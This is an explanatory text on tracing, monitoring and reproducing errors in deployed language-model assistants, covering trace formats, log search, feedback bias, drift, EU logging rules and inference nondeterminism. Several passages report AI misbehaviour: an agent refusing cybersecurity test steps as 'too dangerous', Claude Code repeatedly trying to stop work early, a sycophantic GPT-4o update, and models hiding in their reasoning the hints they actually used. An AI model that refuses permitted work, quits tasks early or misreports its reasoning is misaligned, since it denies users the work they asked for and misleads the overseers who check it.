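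Engineers usually store a trace as a tree of spans. A span records one operation, with its start and end times, its details and the span it belongs to. The headphones trace might have this shape:

```
invoke_agent  returns-assistant      3.1 s
├─ chat          asks for the order  0.8 s
├─ execute_tool  order_lookup        0.2 s
├─ retrieval     policy_pages        0.3 s
└─ chat          writes the answer   1.5 s
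```

If the order lookup had called another agent, that agent's steps would form a separate branch. The tree shows how long each step took and, more usefully here, which results were available to each model call.

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also has fields for the temperature, the seed, the agent's version and the server address. It records the model the application requested separately from the model that produced the response, which matters when a general name such as "gpt-4" points to a dated release such as "gpt-4-0613". Reusing a seed makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it.

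Two features of the conventions limit their use for finding errors. The error-type field applies only when an operation ends in an error, so a fluent wrong answer leaves it empty. System instructions and input messages are recorded only if a team opts in, and the same is true of tool calls and their results, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. A team that keeps the software's default settings could learn that the assistant used 180 tokens at temperature 0.7, but not that it told someone "60 days".

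The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes for generative AI in five versions, 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search that uses the old name can miss newer traces. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found them still marked "Development" on 21 August, with no official release. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that sits between applications and models, and he points out that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. The shop would have to instrument its own search and tools separately.

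### Searching long traces

A trace of one short answer fits on a page, but agent traces are much longer. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) is based on a manual reading of 900 agent traces, most of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The readers started without fixed categories. When they noticed a pattern, such as a model confusing two similarly named columns, they went back to look for it in earlier traces. This method finds errors nobody expected, but few companies could use it every week.

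Querying traces takes less work than the alternatives. An engineer can list every trace that contains "permission denied", hit its token limit, or finished suspiciously fast, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut. Queries work well for text that software generates, because its errors are worded the same way every time, but badly for text that a model generates. Dubois and colleagues ran an agent on 40 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, and got unexpectedly low scores. They read some of the failures and found that the agent had declined steps as "too dangerous". They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few cases but missed clear refusals that used other words.

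Clustering helps when the engineer doesn't know what to search for. A program turns each trace, or a summary of it, into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then groups the traces whose numbers are close. A group of return requests in which customers keep repeating their question, for example, would be worth reading. An error that happened only twice will probably be hidden in a larger group.

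The most flexible method is to have another model read the traces. For the refusals, Dubois and colleagues had a model sort the traces into four categories, from an honest attempt at the task to persistent refusal. In early runs the model sometimes continued the cybersecurity task in the trace instead of grading the trace, so they had to rewrite its instructions. Models used this way also report things that aren't in the trace, and they lose track of details in long ones. Asking for the exact passage behind each verdict reduces the false reports. Splitting a long trace into pieces helps the model keep track of details, but a model that reads only one piece can't detect a contradiction between the first piece and the last.

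*Insights Generator* (2026) takes this further and has model agents test a hypothesis on a whole collection of traces. Each agent first computes statistics on all the traces, then compares 50 to 100 more closely, and submits a verdict with at least eight quotations. It is not allowed to generalise from fewer than 20 compared traces. That rule guards against conclusions drawn from small samples, but it doesn't help if the agent mislabels every trace in the same way. An agent that reads traces is a grader, so its sensitivity and specificity need to be measured, as with any other grader.

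### Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code

In spring 2026 Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She had searched months of logs to find out why, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits her with the resulting analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. But the GitHub user benvanik (2026) presents a report with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, as Claude's work on his own data, so it isn't clear whose sessions these were.

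Claude Code keeps its session files on the user's computer, so the analysis needed no help from Anthropic. Its best measure is a simple count, which doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of the code. Up to 12 February the agent read 6.6 files for each edit it made, and from 8 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

The report links the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display, and that the missing text had probably skewed the analysis. But by the report's estimate, the reasoning had already become 67% shorter by late February, when all of it was still visible, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause, which Cherny also named,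 is a new default from 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason.

InfoQ found that the symptoms closely matched the three faults that Anthropic later admitted, but the dates fit less well. Anthropic dates those changes to 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. The ratio of reads to edits had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and the logs end on 1 April, before the third change. The lower reasoning default of 4 March may have made things worse, but the reasoning began to disappear from view a day later. The report does not split the sessions by reasoning setting, which would have helped to separate the two.

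There are other reasons for caution. The user went from at most three concurrent sessions in February to ten or more in March, on more projects, and a different mix of work could change the ratio by itself. Claude had deleted the January logs. The 6.2% represents only 72 edits, which implies a baseline of about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the later period. The report also emphasizes that a script caught the agent trying to stop early 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote the script in response to those incidents. The report's breakdowns of the 173 add up to 149 by category and 176 by date.

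I'd still count the analysis as good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed for this user, and weak evidence about why.

The report shows how far a user can get with logs alone. The logs lacked the provider's settings, and the report contains a request for Anthropic to include a count of reasoning tokens with each response.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Engineers need the logs because the assistant can't reliably explain why it said 60 days. If asked, it will probably give a plausible reason, such as that it confused two policies, but it generates that reply from the conversation so far, just as it generated the original error. If a serving fault had dropped the most probable token, the conversation would contain no record of the fault, and the model would still produce a reason.

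Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is somewhat better evidence, but still incomplete. Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions and confirmed that the models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under bcherny's post. Other users in that discussion objected that they often find a missing instruction by reading the reasoning. Written reasoning is a good source of ideas about what went wrong, but an engineer has to test those ideas by changing the input. For example, GPT-5.2's mention of Django's release notes in its reasoning alerted OpenAI to contamination.

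The report on Claude Code has the same weakness. Claude wrote it about its own sessions and attributed nearly every lapse to shortened reasoning. But in the closing note Claude wrote, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not."

### What privacy protection costs

The logged fields most useful for explaining an error are often the most sensitive. Customers type addresses, health problems and card numbers into chat windows, and a complete trace preserves all of it. Companies can reduce the risk in several ways, but each makes some errors impossible to investigate.

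Access controls do the least damage to the evidence, since the trace still exists, but they slow down the people who need it. They hampered Anthropic's engineers in 2025. One way round this is to let users submit conversations themselves, although they can report only the errors they notice. Anthropic says that people who sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted reproducible examples made the 2026 repairs possible.

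Redacting personal details before storage can hide the cause of an error. If a lookup tool fails on surnames with an apostrophe, a trace that replaces every surname with "[NAME]" won't show why. Some companies drop the text altogether. TrueFoundry's gateway, for instance, can remove inputs and outputs from exported traces while keeping token counts, timings and model details. Engineers can use that data to investigate why an answer was slow, but they need the text to investigate why it was false.

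Companies with retention limits delete traces after a set time. Some of the silent failures that Wu documented went unnoticed for up to 60 days, so a company that deletes traces after 30 days could not examine how they began. Stored results from an earlier analysis only partly replace the traces. *Transect* (2026), a package for analysing agent logs, can reload its stored results at any time, but it needs the original transcripts to produce a report with excerpts, and without them nobody can check whether a label was right.

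Aggregate analysis avoids showing conversations to people. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and gives analysts descriptions of the groups that include enough different users. Anthropic has also published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Analysts can use methods like these to find, for example, that complaints about returns doubled in March. They can't use them to reconstruct the answer one customer received, and the minimum group size excludes rare errors by design.

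A shop can reduce the conflict by keeping some fields longer than others. The system prompt and the policy pages are its own and contain nothing about customers, so it can keep every version for years and store only the version numbers in each trace. It can delete conversations after a few weeks, except those that a customer has reported and agreed to let it keep. In the headphones case, the version numbers alone would show that the search had returned the 2023 policy.

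### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes logging compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period.

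None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

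A shop's returns assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so these articles wouldn't require the shop to keep any traces. Among high-risk systems, Article 12 lists specific log contents only for those that identify people remotely from biometric data, including the times of each use and the input that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, it states what the logs are for but not which fields they must contain. A hiring system's logs might therefore satisfy the article and still lack the prompt or document version that would explain why the system rejected a particular applicant.

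## Monitoring a system after release

Monitoring means measuring a system regularly while people use it, so that its operators notice when errors become more common or a new kind appears. Operators can use a trace to explain an error only if they read it, and a shop whose returns assistant handles 200,000 requests a month can't read every trace.

The table lists the seven signals the shop can choose from, roughly in order of increasing expense or harm. Incident reports come last because they usually arrive only after somebody has been harmed.

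| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | How quickly it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service metrics, such as response times, error codes and token counts | Outages, timeouts, agents stuck in a loop | Fluent wrong answers | Minutes |
| Automatic checks on outputs | Errors that a rule or a model grader can recognise | Errors that nobody wrote a check for | Seconds, sometimes before the user sees the answer |
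| Graded random samples | Any error common enough to turn up in the sample | Rare errors | Days to weeks |
| User feedback | Errors that annoy people, including unexpected ones | Errors that users don't notice, or that please them | Hours to weeks |
| Staged rollouts and A/B tests | Harm from one particular change | Faults that both versions share, slow effects | Hours for crashes, weeks for small differences |
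| Fixed test questions run on the live system | Changes in the system itself | Everything the questions don't cover | Minutes to a day, depending on the schedule |
| Incident reports | Serious harm, including at other companies | Small harms spread over many people | Weeks to years |

### Service metrics and automatic checks

Most companies already collect service metrics for their other software, so collecting them for an AI system costs almost nothing extra. A typical monitor counts failures over a period of time. One at Microsoft raises a high-severity incident when the failure rate exceeds 4% over an hour.

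Monitors of this kind work less well for AI. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Engineers took about 70% longer on average to contain the AI incidents, partly because reports from people often went to the wrong team first.

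Some of this gap may come from the services being new, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. But many of the monitors were adapted from those for other kinds of service, and users often had to report bad outputs themselves. The study covers one company and ends before agents became common.

A few metrics that are easy to collect are better indicators of quality. The shop can count how often customers repeat a question, how often the assistant hands them to a person, and how many answers it gives without finding any document. The ratio of files read to edits made in the Claude Code logs was one such metric. A sudden change in one of these metrics doesn't prove that errors have increased, but an engineer can use it to choose which traces to read.

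Automatic checks examine the output itself. A program could compare the number of days in every answer with the policy for that customer, and hold back any answer that doesn't match. This would have stopped the 60-day answer if somebody had thought of the check beforehand.

A model grader can check for a wider range of errors, but the number of false alarms grows with the traffic. If 5% of the 200,000 answers are wrong and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, it will produce 9,500 false alarms a month, and engineers will soon stop reading the alerts. The shop can still use the total number of flagged answers to estimate the error rate, after correcting for the grader's mistakes as it would with a benchmark.

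### Graded random samples

To estimate the error rate directly, the shop can draw a random sample of traces each week and have people grade them. The sample includes traces from customers who complained, those who were delighted and the large majority who said nothing, in their true proportions.

Small changes in the error rate take a lot of grading to detect. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, noticing a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 graded answers per period, and noticing a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200. A team that grades 430 answers a week would therefore notice the larger rise within a week or two, but could miss the smaller one for months.

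The graders also need to know what the right answer was at the time of the request, which is another reason to keep old versions of the policy. Sometimes nobody learns the right answer. If a filter blocks a refund, the shop may never learn whether the refund would have been a mistake. Similarly, a bank that rejects a loan application never sees whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Why complaints and ratings are biased

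Feedback buttons collect a biased sample of ratings, even when there are thousands of them, because the quality of an answer affects whether users click.

Suppose 10,000 customers use the assistant in a week and 90% of them get a satisfactory answer. If 1% of the satisfied customers click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the shop receives 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Its approval rating is 47%, although 90% of the answers were satisfactory. If the shop then makes the buttons larger and this doubles the click rate of satisfied customers only, approval rises to 64% without any improvement in the answers.

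*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a real deployment where the estimated share of satisfactory interactions was 34% based on user ratings and 83% after correction. The case comes from an earlier filing by Morandi and Viswanathan.

One proposed correction for uneven rating rates borrows from opinion polling. A program groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all traffic. In its simplest form, this method assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied customers within a topic are equally likely to leave a rating. It therefore corrects for customers rating conversations about refunds more often than those about deliveries, but not for dissatisfied customers leaving ratings more often than satisfied ones.

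Morandi and Viswanathan tested more elaborate versions of the method on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which users would leave ratings. The raw approval rating was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Versions that started with only vague assumptions about how often people rate were off by 22 to 33 points, while a version with rough prior knowledge of those rates was off by 4 to 13.

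The vague versions failed because different situations can produce the same ratings. The shop would also get 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down with an assistant that satisfies only half its customers, if 1.8% of the satisfied customers and 2% of the others leave a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can get the prior knowledge it needs from the feedback channel, without grading any answers. The shop's example casts doubt on this, because the counts are the same in both situations. Grading a random sample of even 100 answers would easily distinguish 90% satisfaction from 50%.

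Comments inside the conversation have a similar bias. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two public collections of chat logs and finds that negative feedback is common in later turns and positive feedback is rare, presumably because a customer with a good answer has no reason to keep typing. Prompts that led to positive feedback were also slightly more toxic than random ones, so positive feedback doesn't prove that the answer was good.

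Ratings also measure satisfaction, not accuracy. The customer who was told he had 60 days probably liked that answer until the shop refused his return. A shop should therefore use feedback mainly to find individual errors, especially kinds it hadn't thought to test for, and should estimate the error rate from a random sample instead.

### Staged rollouts and A/B tests

Many errors begin with a change, so it makes sense to watch the system most closely just after one. In a staged rollout, the shop might use a new prompt for 1% of its traffic, then 10%, then half, and roll it back if harm appears at any stage.

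The first stage mainly protects against disasters. One percent of the shop's traffic is about 67 requests a day. Even if people graded every answer, it would take about a week to collect the 430 needed to notice that the error rate had doubled. Crashes and broken formatting show up much sooner. Finding subtler errors requires the later stages or a longer wait at the early ones.

An A/B test assigns customers at random to the old version or the new one and compares the two groups over the same days. If a sale brings in unusual questions, it affects both groups about equally. If the shop compared this week with last week instead, it couldn't separate the effect of the sale from the effect of the prompt. The shop should assign versions by customer, not by message, so that nobody gets both in one conversation, and its calculation should account for the fact that messages from the same person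 tend to be alike.

Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they look significant increases the risk of a false alarm. Ten equally spaced checks, each with a 5% risk, raise the overall risk to about 19%. The shop can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by using a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold for each check.

The usefulness of an A/B test depends on the outcome it compares. If the shop counts thumbs-up ratings, a version that promises everyone 60 days might win. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 had passed its A/B tests. A test also wouldn't reveal an old policy page in the search index if both versions use the same index.

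### Detecting drift

Errors can also increase without a new release, because of drift. The requests or the right answers may change, or the system may change without its operators knowing, for example when a provider updates a model. Each kind of drift calls for a different response.

**Changes in requests.** Suppose the shop's assistant errs on 15% of questions about gifts and 5% of all others. In November, gifts make up 10% of requests, so the overall error rate is 6%. In December they make up 30%, and the rate rises to 8%, although the system is no worse at either kind of question. To check this, the shop can apply November's proportions to December's two error rates, which gives 6% again. Customers still receive more wrong answers in December, so the shop may want to improve the answers about gifts, but searching for a recent fault would waste time.

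The right answer to a question can change after release, which specialists call concept drift. If the shop extends its return window to 45 days on 1 January and the assistant keeps saying 30, its answers about the window become wrong. Comparing requests and answers with December's won't reveal the error, because neither has changed. The assistant will also keep passing fixed tests that use the old answer key. Only a grader who has the new policy will notice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found monitoring for concept drift in only two of the 94 sources it reviewed, while changes in inputs were among the most commonly monitored properties.

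**Changes in the system.** Here fixed test questions are useful, because if the question and the right answer stay the same, a different response points to the system. A single response isn't enough, since the output varies anyway. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) put the same question to a model many times in separate sessions, group responses that mean the same thing, and record how often each group occurs. They compare the results with a baseline, using measures such as the total variation distance:

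$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of responses in group $i$ at the baseline and $q_i$ is the share now. The distance is the share of responses that would have to move to another group to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no group contains responses from both sets.

Suppose the shop asks about its 30-day return window 200 times, and repeats this in two later weeks:

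| Response | Baseline | Week A | Week B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| "60 days", which is wrong | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Asks for the order number first | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| **Distance from baseline** | | **0.20** | **0.05** |

The distance is four times as large in week A, but the error rate hasn't changed. The assistant has only become more likely to ask for the order number, which may be an improvement. In week B the error rate has doubled. As Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out, this kind of measure can't show whether a change is good or bad.

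The distance of 0.05 in week B would also be hard to distinguish from chance, because two samples of 200 responses from an unchanged system would differ by about 0.04 on average. The shop should track the share of wrong answers separately, and ask the question more often if it wants to detect a rise of this size.

With large samples, by contrast, even trivial changes set off alarms. If gift questions rise from 10.0% to 10.3% of the shop's 200,000 monthly requests, the difference will be highly significant on a standard test, because chance alone would produce one that large only about once in 600 months. Yet with the error rates above, the overall error rate would change by 0.03 percentage points. A statistical alarm shows that something has probably changed, but somebody still has to grade answers to find out whether the change matters.

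### Faults that an average hides

The overall error rate can conceal a serious fault. Suppose the shop runs its model on several pools of servers, and a fault in one pool raises the error rate there from 5% to 25%. If only 0.8% of requests reach this pool, the overall rate becomes

$$0.992 \times 5\% + 0.008 \times 25\% = 5.16\%$$

The shop would have to grade about 295,700 answers in each period to detect a rise from 5.00% to 5.16% with the same power and false-alarm risk as before. That is more than it produces in a month. Meanwhile, 400 of the 1,600 customers using the faulty pool each month would get wrong answers, instead of the usual 80.

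Comparing the faulty pool directly with a healthy one takes about 46 answers from each. The formula is rough when errors are this few, so 60 would be safer, and an engineer could still grade them in an afternoon. Mixing the faulty pool with everything else shrinks the difference from 20 points to 0.16, a factor of 125. The sample size grows with the square of that factor, so the engineer would have to grade several thousand times as many answers.

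The comparison is possible only if each trace records which pool handled the request. It is better to send a set of fixed test questions to each pool, because if the shop sends 50 an hour through the normal route, the faulty pool will receive only about one every two and a half hours. Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 also affected only some requests or machines, and overall averages hid them.

The shop should therefore split its error rates by version, route and user group. The version includes the prompt and the search index as well as the model. The route is the path a request takes through servers, regions and tools. User groups might be members and non-members, or people writing in different languages. A fault in the Spanish policy page could affect every Spanish speaker but barely change the average error rate.

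Splitting the data also produces more false alarms. If the shop compares 200 groups at the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about ten false alarms even when nothing is wrong. Dividing the threshold by 200 brings the risk of at least one false alarm back to about 5%, but it raises the sample needed from 46 to about 120 per group, or about 24,000 graded answers in total. The shop would therefore probably use a model grader for the first pass and have people check the groups that stand out. According to Naveed and colleagues, looking for errors in subgroups gets less attention than simpler methods such as thresholds.

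Some errors become visible only when data from several tasks are combined. Hospitals may use the same model to summarise a patient's stay, write up a consultation from a recording, and draft discharge instructions. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring such tasks together because all three depend on the model's ability to summarise. They call this capability-based monitoring. In their imagined example, each task produces only a few reports of missing information, which form a pattern only when combined. The cause is that the model omits facts when the input is too long, and one change that shortens the input fixes all three tasks.

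Detecting a rise in omissions from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 graded summaries, so 800 from each task would be too few separately but enough together. But if the fault affected only the discharge instructions, combining the tasks would dilute it, just as the healthy servers diluted the faulty pool. A hospital would therefore need to check the tasks both separately and together. Kellogg and colleagues, whose paper is a proposal and reports no trial, expect that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring and human oversight.

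### What is known about monitoring in practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field in March 2026 under the number AI 800-4. For this document, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop was for federal staff, another for outside experts, and the third for members of a NIST consortium. (The attendance figures add up to 216, although the total given is "over 250".) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

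- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to the people who use it?
- Security: can people attack or misuse it?
- Compliance: does it follow laws and other rules?
- Large-scale impacts: how does it affect people and society more widely?

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security a smaller share. This may mean researchers have neglected problems that practitioners meet often. One participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy.

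The main gap is a lack of trusted standards. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and how to respond when a monitor found something unusual. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, agreed baselines, and ways to detect drift. Logs are scattered across systems, and companies share little information with each other. Cost and competitive pressure also discourage monitoring. The workshops produced a useful list of difficulties, but they can't show how common each one is, because the organisers invited many of the participants and worked from notes rather than recordings.

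There is also little evidence that existing monitoring methods work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and 57 were other material such as vendors' websites. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported one under offline or controlled conditions, and only nine reported one in live use. The evidence on generative AI comes mostly from vendors. For example, one vendor claims on its website that its tool helps engineers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but a buyer can't tell whether that is true without a comparison.

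No source covered the whole system from incoming data to business results. Tools mostly automate detection and alerts, while people still have to set up the monitors and investigate what the monitors detect. The most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, was working out which component had caused a problem. Almost as many sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills. A company that buys a monitoring tool therefore still needs to decide who reads the alerts and who has the authority to roll back a change.

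### Incident reports

An incident report describes harm or a near miss. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Any shop with a chatbot that handles returns can write a test question based on this case.

The best-known collections of such cases include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. They use different criteria, so their totals aren't comparable. One NIST workshop participant complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". A rise in recorded incidents may therefore reflect more errors, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The databases also don't record how often people used each system without trouble, so nobody can calculate an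 error rate from them.

Small harms are especially likely to go unreported. If the assistant wrongly told 3,000 customers that they had 60 days, each would have a minor dispute with the shop and none would call a newspaper. Companies also have little incentive to report their own errors, and participants in the NIST workshops weren't sure where to send a report about a model's behaviour.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) used public incidents to estimate what share of failures escape monitoring. Bajaj counted an incident as silent if it was discovered only through an audit, complaint or manual review, typically weeks or months later. Of 36 incidents with verifiable public sources, 53% were silent. This is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because failures in some of Bajaj's categories are silent by definition, and a failure that a monitor catches within minutes rarely leads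 to a court case or news report.

Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release, and to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime. The effort must be proportionate to the risks, but the article doesn't specify how many outputs to grade or which signals to use. Like the Act's logging duties, it will have no practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

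Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

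The deadlines don't help with silent errors, because they start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. After reporting an incident, the provider has to investigate it. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

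## Reproducing an error

Before engineers can find the cause of an error, they have to reproduce it. They start with one wrong output, from a complaint or a graded sample, and try to make the same system produce it again under conditions they control. They can try to remove the randomness from decoding in two ways, though neither guarantees the same output. They can set the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always takes the most probable token, or fix the seed, the number that starts the decoder's sequence of random draws.

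### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed aren't enough

Some current models may not accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that OpenAI lets users set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" output.

Where the temperature and seed settings both work, they control only how the decoder chooses from the probabilities, which can differ slightly each time the model processes the same text. In the toy refund example, the decoder selects the order lookup if its random number is below 0.637, the lookup's probability. If the seed produces 0.6368 and that probability falls to 0.6365, the decoder selects escalation instead. At temperature zero, a slight change can alter the choice only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, but long answers contain many near-ties.

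The probabilities vary because computers round. They store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of the order of addition changing a result in BF16, a 16-bit format in which many models run. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

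A model does an enormous number of additions for every token, so the next question is why their order would change. A popular explanation is that the many cores of a GPU (the type of chip that runs most models) finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects this, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time. The AI company traces most of the variation to a different mechanism:

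1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, so the batch size rises and falls with traffic.
2. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, adapt to the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end.
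3. The split changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the probabilities.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the runner-up can move into first place, and the model continues from a different word.

A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though the model's input for that answer doesn't include their requests. The same thing happens on TPUs and CPUs.

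Yuan and colleagues recorded one such flip. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 2.6 million token choices in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. In about 1% of them, the top token was at most about a tenth more likely than the runner-up. At that rate, a 300-token answer would contain about three such near-ties.

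### How much the output varies

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. The lab got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

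The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is strong evidence for the company's explanation.

Both birthplaces are correct, so this experiment doesn't show whether the variation affects accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested that in 2025 by running four small models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. For the two models that don't write out long reasoning, the BF16 figures were below 2 points.

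Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's standard deviation was only about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between configurations. Many of the differences evidently cancelled out or didn't affect the final answer. When Yuan and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers to each AIME problem, the standard deviation between configurations dropped to 1.7 points, and with 64 answers to 0.4.

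### Repeatability across chips, and what it costs

Batch-invariant kernels give the same output only on the same type of chip. Manufacturers' software uses different kernels for different GPUs, and successive generations of NVIDIA's matrix units round differently in ways the company doesn't document. Cooper and colleagues ran three models at temperature zero on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems.

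In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chip and found variation of a similar size on all four. The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

One remedy is to calculate in FP32. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that this works because most kernels already do their internal arithmetic in 32 bits, and most of the error arises when they round their results to 16 bits to pass them on. But FP32 is slow and uses more memory, so researchers have looked for more efficient methods. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Zhu and colleagues' HEAL approximates 32-bit accuracy on 16-bit hardware. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse fixes the order of addition so that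 it depends only on the size of the matrices.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a batch-invariant mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The overheads below come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | What can change without changing the output | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Batch size | 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26 (55 before optimisation) |
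| LMSYS's SGLang mode | Batch size | 34% more time on average |
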